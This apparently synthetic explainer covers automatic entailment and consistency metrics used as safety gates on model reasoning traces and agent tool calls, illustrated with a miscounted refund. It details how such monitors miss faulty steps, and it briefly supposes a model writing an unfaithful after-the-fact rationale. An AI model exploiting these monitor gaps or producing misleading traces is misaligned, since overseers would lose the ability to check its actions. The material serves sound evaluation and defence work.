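# Automatic entailment and coherence metrics as safety gates for model reasoning

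## What would it mean to gate a model's reasoning with an automatic score?

An automatic entailment or coherence metric is a program that gives a numerical score for how well a text is supported by whatever it should be based on. Researchers developed many of these metrics to check machine-written summaries against the original articles. Large language models now often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the same tools, along with newer ones, can score those steps. The score becomes a safety gate when a system lets the model's output or action go ahead only if the score is above a chosen threshold.

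The written steps are usually called a reasoning trace. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, places the trace between the query and the answer, where the query is everything the model is given (the question and any retrieved documents). Many metrics also require splitting the trace into steps. Sentence or paragraph breaks can serve as boundaries, but the amount of reasoning in each step then depends on how the model lays out its text.

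Errors in a trace do more harm when the model can act. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) defines an agent as a language model running in a loop. It takes a goal, calls tools such as a database lookup or a payment function, and continues until the model judges the job done. The agent pipeline is that loop plus the records it draws on, the tools, and any checks or people along the way. *Think Before You Act* (2026) points out that many such loops execute a tool call as soon as the model proposes it. An unauthorised change to a record may be harder to undo than a wrong sentence.

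### A refund agent that miscounts

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, because it calls for judgement that fixed rules handle badly. Suppose a shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks for one, the agent looks up the order, and the trace runs:

1. Delivery took place on 3 March.
2. The customer requested the refund on 5 April.
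3. That is 28 days.
4. 28 is under 30, so the request qualifies.
5. Issue the refund.

Steps 1 and 2 match the record, but step 3 is wrong because the true gap is 33 days. It is easy to get 28 by counting from 3 March to the end of the month and forgetting the five days of April. Step 4 follows logically from that false premise, and step 5 then moves money. The whole chain reads smoothly, and a busy supervisor could easily approve it.

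### Entailment, strict and loose

Most of the metrics start from entailment, a relation between two texts called the premise and the hypothesis. In linguistics, the premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true. Language technology uses a looser definition. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, quotes the annotation guidelines of an early shared task, which told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) similarly defines entailment by whether a typical person would infer from the text that the hypothesis is true.

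Two of Poliak's examples show what this does and does not require. "Kessler's team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries" counts as entailing that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults there. The inference isn't strictly valid, since some adults might have been interviewed twice, but an ordinary reader would accept it. A statement can also be true without being entailed. The premise that Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany does not entail that he is a Wimbledon champion, although he is one, because the premise gives no grounds for concluding it.

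A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that sorts such pairs into entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the premise is that a woman is talking on the phone, "a woman is sleeping" is a contradiction, while "a woman is walking her dog" is neutral because it may or may not be true. The loose definition does little harm in simple cases like these, but it matters a good deal for step 3 of the refund trace, where only one number is right and a typical person reading at normal speed may not do the arithmetic.

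### Four ways for a step to fail

Whether a step follows is only one of the things a person might want to know about a trace. Lee and Hockenmaier found so little agreement on terms that they regrouped the criteria in use under four headings.

Groundedness means that a step agrees with the information in the query. If the agent had written "delivery took place on 13 March" when the order record showed 3 March, the step would be ungrounded, even if the rest of the reasoning was sensible.

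A step is valid if it follows without error from earlier steps and the given information. The step "That is 28 days" fails this test. The survey describes two working versions of the criterion. In work on factual and commonsense questions, a step tends to count as valid if earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it. In work on mathematics and logic, the calculation or deduction must be correct. This second version is stricter, and it is the one required for calculating a refund window.

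A step is coherent if everything it relies on has already appeared. "Taking off the five-day holiday extension leaves 28 days" is incoherent if nobody has mentioned an extension. A valid step can still be incoherent. Jumping from the two dates to "so the request is too late" would be valid, since a reader can work out the 33 days between them, but the trace would be missing a step. How much a trace may leave out is partly a matter of taste. The survey cites two teams who annotated the same science explanations and disagreed over whether the trivial sentence "a part of something is present in that something" was a necessary step.

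Utility is whether a step helps reach the correct answer. "The customer has ordered from this shop before" may be true and on record, but it doesn't help answer a question about dates. Some researchers measure utility as progress along a known solution, and others as the estimated chance of reaching the right answer from that point.

One step can fail on several counts at once, and a failure on one implies little about the others. In particular, a correct answer does not mean the steps before it are valid. If the customer's request came on 28 March and the trace gave the gap as 22 days instead of 25, the refund would still be correct, because both numbers are within the 30-day limit, but the reasoning would be wrong. This is common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a study of human-checked mathematics solutions in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on an olympiad-level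 problem set. The same miscount will eventually lead to a wrong refund decision, which is a reason to check the steps as well as the outcome.

The refund trace meets most of these criteria. Steps 1 and 2 are grounded, nothing is invented, and step 4 is valid given step 3. Only a test of step 3's validity would identify the actual error. A very strict groundedness check might also lower step 3's score, but for a poor reason. AWS sells such a check, and according to its *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the stricter "Classic" tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. That rule would penalize "28 days" because the figure is not in the order record, and it would penalize the correct "33 days" for the same reason.

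### Faithfulness, and a word with two meanings

All four criteria concern the text of the trace, whereas faithfulness is whether the trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and notes that an explanation can have either one without the other.

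If the customer's threat of a bad review had tipped the model towards paying, and the model had added the date arithmetic afterwards as a respectable reason, the trace would be unfaithful whether or not the arithmetic was right. If the model had instead miscounted and acted on the miscount, the trace would be faithful but wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats validity and faithfulness as separate targets for this reason. It suggests testing faithfulness by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes with it. Nobody observes the decision process directly, though, so researchers rely on proxies whose results can differ across tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. A metric that only compares one piece of text with another does not measure that process,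 and this gap becomes serious when a model can benefit from a tidy trace.

The word "faithful" can mislead. In research on summarization, it means faithful to the source text, which is groundedness. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) and *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) both use it this way. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) found authors using "faithfulness", "factual errors" and "factual consistency" for much the same phenomenon. Lee and Hockenmaier found both senses of "faithful" in work on reasoning traces, where the more common one is consistency with the query and the earlier steps. So a high "faithfulness score" advertised in a product or paper may mean only that the text agrees with a document. "Consistency metric" would be a clearer name for such a score.

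### What happens when a check fails

A gate is a check whose result decides what happens next. Afoud and Wu use the term only for deterministic program logic, such as a pattern match or a test run, and call a model-based check a judge. *Think Before You Act* uses "gate" more broadly, for a check that combines code with a model's probabilities. A gate built on a learned score fits only this broader definition.

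The bluntest way to handle a failed check is to block the response. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a check in which a language model judges whether the evidence entails the answer. The check converts the model's reply to a score between 0 and 1, and the chatbot refuses to respond if the score is below 0.5. If the judging model reaches its token limit before giving a verdict, the score is 0 and the response is blocked. AWS lets the customer set the threshold. At 0.7, the service blocks any response that scores lower on grounding or relevance. It doesn't accept a threshold of 1, because that would block everything.

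Giving an agent a chance to revise a flagged action is often more useful than refusing it. In *Think Before You Act* the system, JevAct, intercepts calls that would change a record and returns flagged ones to the agent with a note explaining the problem. For the refund, the note might say that the dates are 33 days apart. The agent gets two revisions, and the next proposal then goes through unchecked so that the gate can never block the agent indefinitely. Afoud and Wu's system instead declines to answer when the retries run out, and reports the level at which the work failed. JevAct's policy is reasonable for a weather report, but it means that an agent that keeps proposing a bad payment will eventually make it. Designers also cannot rely on retries to correct the work. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found that checks of this type could intercept non-compliant actions in up to 94% of episodes,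 but the agents frequently failed to correct the action within the turn limit.

The third possibility is to hand the case to a person. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a run pauses before executing a tool that cancels orders, and the same run resumes after someone approves or rejects the call. OpenAI's guide for agent builders suggests rating each tool by factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, and using the rating to decide when to pause.

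A gate can also respond more mildly. NVIDIA's software can attach a warning instead of blocking. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes an option that rewrites the flagged text to match the source, so that an interest rate given as 5% becomes the 4.5% on file. Rewriting works for a chatbot's answer, but in the refund trace, correcting "28" to "33" achieves nothing unless the agent then reconsiders steps 4 and 5 before the payment function runs. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect, since a check on the agent's final message may come too late.

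### Why people want a score to do this

Automatic scores are attractive because a company whose agent handles thousands of requests a day cannot have a person read every trace. A small trained metric takes little compute. AlignScore, a consistency metric that NVIDIA's software supports, is much faster than asking a language model to check its own answer, according to NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration*. JevAct's decision model answers all its questions about a proposed call in one pass without generating any text. Microsoft offers a fast mode for live applications and lists reduced manual review of high-volume content as a reason to use automatic correction.

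These metrics also work without a reference answer, which benchmarks have but live refund requests do not. The AWS check takes only a source, a query and the response, so it can run on every output, including ones nobody would have thought to sample. Even if the score is sometimes wrong, some protection on every transaction may well be worth more than careful review of one in a hundred, particularly if most errors are crude.

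### Screening and certification

The effect of a gate depends on how people interpret a pass. Screening removes some bad traces but doesn't guarantee that any particular trace that gets through is sound. Two rates describe how well a screen works: recall, the share of faulty traces it catches, and the false alarm rate, the share of sound traces it blocks. As long as recall is higher than the false alarm rate, faulty traces make up a smaller share of what passes than of what came in. Even a fairly weak metric can provide this benefit.

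Certification is a justified statement that a passing trace is sound, with known assumptions and a bound on the error. The statement might be statistical, for example that at most one in a thousand passing traces is faulty, provided that future requests resemble those in the test sample. Or it might guarantee a single property. A few lines of code that subtract the delivery date from the request date can certify that no request they pass is late, assuming that the recorded dates are right and that the policy counts calendar days. The code would have stopped the refund at step 3, but it checks only the time limit, so a request from someone who never bought the item could still pass. Afoud and Wu, who "claim no formal guarantees" for their own deterministic checks, make the general point that such a check is repeatable but will pass any output that is wrong in a way it does not test for.

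A learned score has that limitation and is also inexact. A score of 0.93 can be read as a 93% chance that the trace is sound only if someone has compared scores with outcomes on traces like those the gate will check. Vendors mostly describe their scores as a way to screen outputs. AWS, for example, explains that a higher threshold makes hallucinated content less likely in the application, but does not name a level at which it becomes rare enough to ignore. JevAct counts a policy question as failed only when its model puts the probability of "yes" at 0.05 or lower, and counts any higher probability in the agent's favour. A pass from the model's half of that gate therefore means only that no probability was that low. The rule is sensible for limiting false alarms, but a pass is a poor reason to believe that the refund is due. A shop that uses the gate as a screen still has to budget for the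 bad refunds it misses and keep looking for them.

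## How do entailment and question-answering metrics produce a score?

Most of the older consistency metrics date from 2020 to 2024 and are of two types. An entailment metric tests whether the source supports each sentence of the output. A question-answering metric generates questions from the output and tests whether the source gives the same answers. Both types of score depend heavily on how the program splits the text and combines the partial results.

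*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example of both metrics. The source reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The summary wrongly claims that the Knicks beat the Bucks, and both metrics correctly give it a low score. For the entailment metric, an NLI model estimates the probability that each source sentence entails the summary, 0.03 for the first and 0.08 for the second, and the metric returns the higher figure. The question-answering metric selects "the Bucks" from the summary, generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", finds the answer "the Rockets" in the source, and scores the match between the two answers at 0.20.

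### Entailment, one pair of sentences at a time

The obvious method is to give an NLI model the whole article as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis, but early attempts did poorly. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite one in which ordinary NLI models reached 52% accuracy, barely above chance. They attribute this to a mismatch in length, since NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences. In their own example, an NLI model given both full texts assigns a 0.91 probability of entailment, even though the article doesn't support the last sentence of the three-sentence summary.

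SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. The example article has four sentences, which makes twelve pairs, with these entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
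| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The program keeps the highest value in each column, because a summary sentence needs support from only one place in the article. It then averages the three maxima to get 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the score would be 0.985. In general, the score is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i E_{ij}$, where $E_{ij}$ is the probability that article sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, and $N$ is the number of sentences in the summary.

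This version is called zero-shot because it needs no training beyond that of the NLI model. Each summary sentence's score depends on a single extreme value, so one wrongly high probability is enough to make an unsupported sentence look sound, and a long article makes such an error more likely. The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column and sorts its values into a histogram. With five bins, the first column above would have two values in the lowest bin, one in the middle and one at the top. The real metric uses 50 bins. A small trained layer then converts the histogram into a score for that sentence. This layer has so few weights that 10,000 artificial examples were enough to train it. SummaC-Conv then averages the sentence scores as before. It did better in tests than the zero-shot version, but it is harder to inspect because a low score can no longer be traced to one article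 sentence.

Both versions have trouble when a summary sentence combines facts from two places, since the NLI model receives only one article sentence at a time. Laban and colleagues also tried blocks of two sentences, which worked about as well as single ones. Checking one sentence at a time is a serious limitation for the refund trace, because the delivery date is in step 1 and the request date is in step 2. Neither sentence alone entails any number of days, so the correct "That is 33 days" would probably get a low score, as would the incorrect "That is 28 days".

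### Larger chunks and different training data

AlignScore, the 2023 metric that NVIDIA's software supports, keeps the same two operations, a maximum and then an average, but changes their inputs. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it works. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens, or a few paragraphs, so that each sentence of the output can be checked against several sentences of evidence at once. The underlying model was also trained on much more than NLI data. Its developers converted examples from seven kinds of task, including question answering, paraphrase and fact verification, into 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim.

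Some of that data was poor. Question-answering datasets rarely include wrong answers, so the developers generated some, and many of these matched or nearly matched the right answer. Wang and colleagues cleaned the data, kept about a tenth of it and got a better model. They also found that AlignScore was erratic on names and numbers. A claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains are typically "2,000 ft" high scored 0.98, but the score fell to 0.02 when they removed the comma. A claim that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" still scored 0.97. They largely repaired both faults by adding training examples with altered names and numbers. A refund gate would mostly check dates and amounts, so it makes sense to test such a metric on small changes like these before using it.

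*MiniCheck* (2024) addresses the problem of merged facts through its training data. One of its examples is a talk-show transcript in which a guest accepts that airlines can't control the weather but blames them for their labour problems. According to the summary, experts disagree with the airlines on both points. To reject that sentence, a checker has to test each fact in it and combine remarks from different parts of the conversation.

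To train for this, the developers had GPT-3.5 break a claim into its separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only together, and it then wrote a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving one sentence out produces a very similar document that no longer supports the claim. A second procedure starts from real documents, removes one sentence at a time, and tests which claims the remaining text still supports. The two procedures produced about 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing NLI dataset to train two of their three models.

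MiniCheck scores how well a document supports a sentence, and by default counts the sentence as supported if the score is above 0.5. Given several documents, it uses the highest score. It merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single "unsupported" label, and it doesn't need another program to split sentences into facts first. But it assumes that each sentence makes sense on its own. "That is 28 days" does not, so a developer would first have to rewrite the step as something like "The customer requested the refund 28 days after delivery". Even then, MiniCheck is trained to combine stated facts in general, which doesn't make it reliable at calendar arithmetic.

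### The average can hide a bad step

Suppose a checker does catch the miscount and gives step 3 of the refund trace an invented score of 0.10, while steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 each get an invented 0.95. The average is (4 × 0.95 + 0.10) ÷ 5 = 0.78, so a gate with a threshold of 0.7 lets the refund through even though the checker scored the faulty step correctly. If the gate used the minimum instead, the trace would score 0.10 and fail.

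Longer traces make this worse because each step counts for less of the average. If every other step scores 0.95, a twenty-step trace with one step at 0.10 still averages 0.91, and one with five such steps averages 0.74. With the other steps at 0.95, a single step that scores zero cannot pull the average below 0.7 in a trace of four or more steps.

In SummaC, Laban and colleagues found that taking the average worked better than taking the minimum, even though the benchmark counts a summary as inconsistent if it contains any error. Balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries) was 72.1% with the average and 68.8% with the minimum. The likely reason is that under a minimum, one mistaken low score from the checker gives the whole text a low score. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a checker wrongly gives a low score to 2% of sound steps, independently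 of one another. A gate on the minimum would then block about 10% of sound five-step traces and a third of sound twenty-step ones.

Summaries in that benchmark mostly have three sentences or fewer, and one wrong sentence usually doesn't make the others wrong. In the refund trace, steps 4 and 5 depend on step 3, so there is more reason to use the minimum score. But traces can also be long, and taking the minimum over more steps causes more false alarms.

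*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, which uses a language model to split a response into small claims and a compact NLI model to test each one. The NLI model compares the claim with the whole source, then with halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths of it, for up to 31 chunks. The claim's score is the highest entailment probability from any chunk minus the highest contradiction probability from any chunk. HallDetect combines the claim scores with a geometric mean, which low values pull down more than they would an ordinary average, and it flags the whole response if any claim scores zero or less. Oukelmoun and colleagues argue that support works more like a conjunction than an average, because one contradicted claim can spoil an answer. The geometric mean of the invented refund scores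 is 0.61, which would fail the 0.7 threshold.

The passing threshold has no standard meaning. Laban and colleagues chose a separate one for each dataset, using human-labeled examples. A score of 0.7 may indicate weaker support on one metric than on another, so a company that swaps metrics without resetting the threshold changes how strict its gate is, perhaps without noticing.

### Questions in place of sentence pairs

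*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, an early and influential question-answering metric. A program marks names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers. A trained model then writes 100 candidate questions to fit them, and filtering keeps 20. A second model answers each remaining question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The QAGS score is the word overlap between the two answers, averaged over all the questions.

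Their example is a rugby report in which Joel Moon scored his first try of the season and Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin. The summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield and says Hall was "sent to Leeds Rhino". The answer to "Who scored their first try of the season?" is Sinfield in the summary but Moon in the article. A second question, about who was sent to Leeds Rhino, has no answer in the article. A third, about the number of matches, has the answer "six matches" in both. Only the third question has matching answers, so on these three alone the summary would score one third.

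Counting shared words is a crude way to compare answers, since "LA" and "Los Angeles" share none. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) uses an NLI model instead, and adapts the method to chatbots that draw on a document, which takes the place of the article. The document's answer is the premise and the chatbot's answer is the hypothesis, with the question placed before each for context. Entailment scores 1, while a contradiction or an unanswerable question scores 0. If the NLI model returns "neutral", Q² falls back on counting shared words.

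One chatbot wrote that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species", based on a document that called the panda a "conservation reliant vulnerable species". Nearly all the words match, but the meaning has changed. For the question "What are they reliant on?", Q² extracted "vulnerable species" from the reply and "conservation" from the document, and scored the pair 0. It did less well with a reply that called purple the speaker's favourite colour and correctly placed it between red and blue. One generated question was "What is purple?", which the reply answered with "my favorite color". The document gave a different answer, so the personal remark lowered an accurate reply's score. About 6 to 8% of the hand-picked replies, and around 20% of randomly chosen ones, produced no usable question. For these, Q² applies the NLI model to the whole reply.

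Fabbri and colleagues built QAFactEval by replacing one component of this pipeline at a time to see which mattered. Performance depended heavily on the model that writes the questions and little on the one that answers them. Replacing the best question writer with a smaller one reduced balanced accuracy from 77.5% to 67.0% on their development data. Oddly, the best question writer produced long, clumsy questions that copied much of the summary. For a summary about a football pundit, it wrote "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" The answering model found the right phrase, and the match scored 1.00. A more fluent question, "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", led to a vaguer answer that scored only 0.30.

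The other important component decides whether a question has an answer at all. A model that must always answer will guess when the article contains no answer. If a summary attaches a real name from the article to the wrong event, the model may well guess that name, making the false statement look like a perfect match. QAFactEval avoids this by giving 0 to any question it finds unanswerable from the article. It also discards questions that are unanswerable from the summary itself, since these probably result from errors in question generation. Removing both safeguards lowered accuracy to 67.4%. However, the first safeguard can wrongly reject answerable questions. For the summary sentence "The band will perform two shows", which closely followed the article, the model classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable and scored it 0.

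The refund trace causes the same problem here as it did with sentence pairs. A good question for step 3 would be "How many days after delivery did the customer ask for a refund?" The answering models in QAGS and Q² can only copy text from the source, and the order record has two dates but no count of days. The models can't answer the question from the record, so 28 and 33 would both score 0.

### Errors that each family catches and misses

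*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) sorts summary errors into types and tests how much each type contributes to a metric's agreement with human judgments. The entailment metrics it tested did well on errors about who did what and on material not in the source. The question-answering metrics did badly on discourse errors, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or a false link between two statements. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) similarly found that SummaC's scores track wrong names and material from outside the article.

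*Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) suggests that entailment metrics may also miss discourse errors when they test each sentence separately. A summary can copy two true sentences from an article but omit the one between them, so that "he" now refers to somebody else. In the FRANK comparison, DAE, which tests entailment for the grammatical links between words, handled such errors best. For a reasoning trace, the links between statements are a large part of what needs checking. If a trace says "so the request qualifies", comparing "the request qualifies" with a source does little to test whether it follows from the earlier statements.

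Question-answering metrics can also miss errors because their questions usually cover only names and noun phrases. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that roughly a quarter of the wrong words in their test summaries lay outside such phrases. If an agent's trace changed "the shop may refund" to "the shop must refund", these questions could miss the error because the nouns would still be correct.

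The main finding of Kamoi and colleagues is that these metrics locate errors poorly, even though each question targets one phrase and a failed question ought to show where the error is. They compared the phrases that QAFactEval and QuestEval (an earlier metric of this kind) marked as wrong with the words that human annotators had marked. Both metrics did worse than a trivial rule that flags any important word missing from the source.

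A question-answering metric can mark a correct phrase as wrong when the question about it repeats an error from elsewhere in the summary. In one example, a summary correctly mentions someone collecting matchbox labels but adds the unsupported detail that this had gone on for 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the metric generates "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article mentions nothing collected for 15 years, so the question has no answer, and the metric marks "matchbox labels" as wrong. Shorter questions copy fewer errors but can be ambiguous. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that names a single county but several in the full article. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions for 150 summaries, and no fixed question length solved the problem.

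A copied error does little harm to the overall verdict, because it can arise only in a summary that already contains another error. It may therefore be acceptable in a gate that only blocks actions, but it is more serious in one like JevAct's, which returns a flagged action with a note on what to fix. The note might mark the delivery date for correction when the date was right and the count was wrong.

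Kamoi and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer entailment metrics. They point out that a long question and its answer together contain nearly the whole sentence, so checking them against the source is already a weak entailment test that takes more steps. Fabbri and colleagues had found that entailment and question-answering metrics make somewhat different errors, and that a combined score did better than either alone. Both can be right, but for a gate that has to explain itself, the argument for entailment seems stronger. Entailment is also much faster. On the same hardware, the entailment metric SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, while two question-answering metrics processed between 20 and 40.

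### Language models as judges

A prompted language model can do all of this in one step. The judge in *JANUS* (2026), a study of how models slant true information to suit a goal, receives six numbered facts and a numbered list of the sentences in a response. For each sentence, it returns the numbers of the facts that the sentence states. The result is a grid much like SummaC's, with yes or no in place of probabilities.

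Other judges grade the whole answer. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests a chatbot that answers questions about student policy, uses GPT-5.4 to rate groundedness from 0 to 2, with three graded examples in the prompt. The judge receives the same retrieved passages as the chatbot. Without them, it might rate a statement as grounded because it is true in general, even if it has no basis in the policy. A third design, used by FActScore for long answers, splits the text into small facts and reports the share that the judge finds supported. Because this share is an average, a single unsupported fact can go unnoticed in the score as easily as it can with SummaC.

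A judge's main advantage is flexibility. A developer can describe in words what should count as an error, and can include the customer's question, the refund policy and the earlier steps. The judge can also work out the number of days itself before giving a verdict, and then name the step that went wrong. Smaller checkers accept much less input. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system for fact-checking peer reviews of research papers, splits each comment into premises and verifies them one by one. When its developers replaced their usual verifier with MiniCheck, which cannot take a question as input, they had to check every premise against the paper, and the results got worse.

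Judges cost more, particularly when they must read a long source and write out their reasoning each time. Oukelmoun and colleagues also mention that judges have limited reproducibility and tend to favour their own output. Cherif (2026) adds in *HalluScan* that a judge can itself hallucinate, so its explanation may contain the kind of error it is supposed to catch.

Some newer checkers sit between the two. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with 8 billion parameters to return a verdict with an explanation. Training rewards an explanation if it helps a weaker model reach the correct verdict. This is a sensible test of whether the explanation is useful, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful, since FaithLens could have reached its verdict in some other way. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes a similar model, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, which also has 8 billion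 parameters. It answers yes or no and can show its reasoning if asked.

### Which checkers are in use in 2026

Prompted judges are common in 2026. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for questions about long documents, compared several for checking individual facts, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and chose Qwen3.6-Plus for its agreement with human labels and its price. Small trained checkers remain an option where cost or speed matters. The PremiseCheck experiments included two MiniCheck models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. NLI models are still used as components. In HallDetect, for example, a language model prepares the claims and a much smaller classifier tests them.

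Question-answering pipelines are now largely unused. Cherif sorts current detection methods into four families, none of which is a question-answering metric. Two are NLI and language-model judges. The other two measure how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times, which requires no source. QAGS still appears in HallDetect's tests, but only as a set of human-labeled summaries.

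## How closely do the scores match human judgement?

Researchers test a consistency metric by running it on texts that people have already labelled and comparing its scores with the labels. The result of this test, called a meta-evaluation, depends heavily on whether they compare averages or individual scores. A metric's average scores over hundreds of texts can follow human judgement almost perfectly even when its score for any one text is a poor guide, and a gate has to pass or block each text individually.

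### Correlation across systems, correlation across examples, and AUC

For a long time the usual test was system-level correlation, which checks whether summarization programs with higher average metric scores also get higher average human ratings. If $m_{ij}$ is the metric's score for program $j$'s summary of document $i$, $h_{ij}$ is the human rating, and $N$ is the number of documents, the test is the correlation between $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_{ij}$ and $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_{ij}$ across programs. With 100 documents and 16 programs, as in *Extractive is not Faithful*, this reduces 1,600 summaries to 16 pairs of averages.

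System-level correlation is a reasonable test for choosing between programs, but nearly useless for judging a gate. Suppose a shop tries three refund agents whose traces are faulty 5%, 15% and 25% of the time, and a metric gives them average scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The system-level correlation is perfect. But the metric could produce these averages by scoring only each agent's writing style, so that all of an agent's traces get the same score. Used as a gate on any one agent, it would then pass every trace or block every trace.

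Even for choosing between programs, the correlation can be misleading. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) looked only at pairs of programs with similar automatic scores, the usual situation in practice. For these pairs, their best estimate of the correlation between human judgement and ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, was close to zero. A high correlation over a wide range of programs may mean only that the metric separates very good programs from very bad ones.

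Correlation across examples compares each text's score with the human rating of the same text. This is closer to what a gate does, but the result depends on how people rated the texts. *Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries* (Fischer, Remus and Biemann, 2022) gives the example of a source that reads "I love you" and a summary that reads "I hate you". Annotators using a five-point scale would probably choose 1 or 2, equivalent to 25% at most. Annotators who mark wrong words would mark only "hate", so two of the three words would be correct and the rating would be 66%. On a dataset with marked words, the best metric was BERTScore, which matches words by meaning, with a correlation of 0.50. On a dataset with five-point ratings, its correlation was 0.17 and another metric came first. The labelling scheme explains only part of this difference, because the team had also tuned its metrics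 with the first dataset in mind.

ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs only a yes-or-no label for each text. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, with ties counting half. Suppose two sound traces score 0.9 and 0.6, and two faulty ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The sound trace scores higher in three of the four sound-and-faulty pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect metric gives 1. *TRUE* (2022), a large comparison of metrics, recommends AUC over correlation because it is easier to interpret and act on. AUC also needs no threshold, but a gate does, and two metrics with the same AUC can catch very different shares of faulty traces at the low false alarm rates a busy service could tolerate.

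Some tests use the metric to score two versions of the same text. *BUMP* (2022) pairs a correct summary with a near-copy that contains an error, and counts how often the metric gives the faulty copy the lower score. In a similar test by Fischer and colleagues, an entailment metric scored the correct sentence higher in 88.5% of pairs, compared with 83.9% for crowd workers. The same method had a correlation of only 0.37 with human ratings on the dataset with marked words. Within a pair, the subject and most of the wording are the same, so even a tiny difference in score is informative, but a gate has only one trace to score and no second version to compare it with.

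### Injected errors and real ones

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) show in *GO FIGURE* that a metric can behave differently on average than it does on single cases. They took human-written summaries of news stories and dialogues and inserted one, two or three errors into each. A usable metric's average should fall as the errors accumulate, both for errors in names and for other errors, and across different kinds of text.

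Most of the ten metrics did well on at least part of this test. On one-sentence BBC summaries with errors in names, BERTScore averaged 83.53 with one error, 83.36 with two and 83.21 with three. Its correlation with the number of errors was −1.00, the best possible value, but this was calculated from three averages that differ by only about a third of a point. On the same summaries, the average scores of two versions of ROUGE rose with the number of errors of other kinds, when they should have fallen.

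The team then annotated errors in 250 machine-written news summaries and 250 machine-written dialogue summaries. No metric had a correlation stronger than 0.17 with these annotations. BERTScore reached that figure on news, but on dialogue its correlation was 0.03 in the wrong direction. The score from FEQA, a question-answering metric, had fallen steeply with injected errors, from 23 to 16 on the BBC summaries, yet it had almost no correlation with real errors in either domain. This is probably because summaries differ in many ways besides their errors, and those differences affect the score more than the errors do. Injected errors are still an easy way to rule out a bad metric, since the metrics that moved the wrong way on altered BBC summaries tended to do so on machine-written ones too.

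### Eleven datasets and no overall winner

*TRUE* tested 12 metrics on individual texts. It used 11 datasets, covering summaries, chatbot replies, fact verification and paraphrases, and converted their labels to yes or no. The best average AUC was 0.815 (81.5 on the paper's 100-point scale), from an NLI model with 11 billion parameters that compares whole texts. SummaC's zero-shot version averaged 0.814, and Q², rebuilt with larger models, averaged 0.807. The next best metric averaged 0.722. These averages leave out two datasets that overlapped with SummaC's training data. An AUC of 0.81 means that, given one text labelled yes and one labelled no, a metric ranks them in the wrong order nearly one time in five.

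NLI methods scored best on six of the eleven datasets and Q² on four. On the remaining one, a set of chatbot replies, even plain word overlap beat the NLI methods and Q², because the unsupported replies happened to share far fewer words with the source. The large NLI model's AUC ranged from 0.727 to 0.932 across datasets, so its average would have been a poor predictor of its AUC on a new one.

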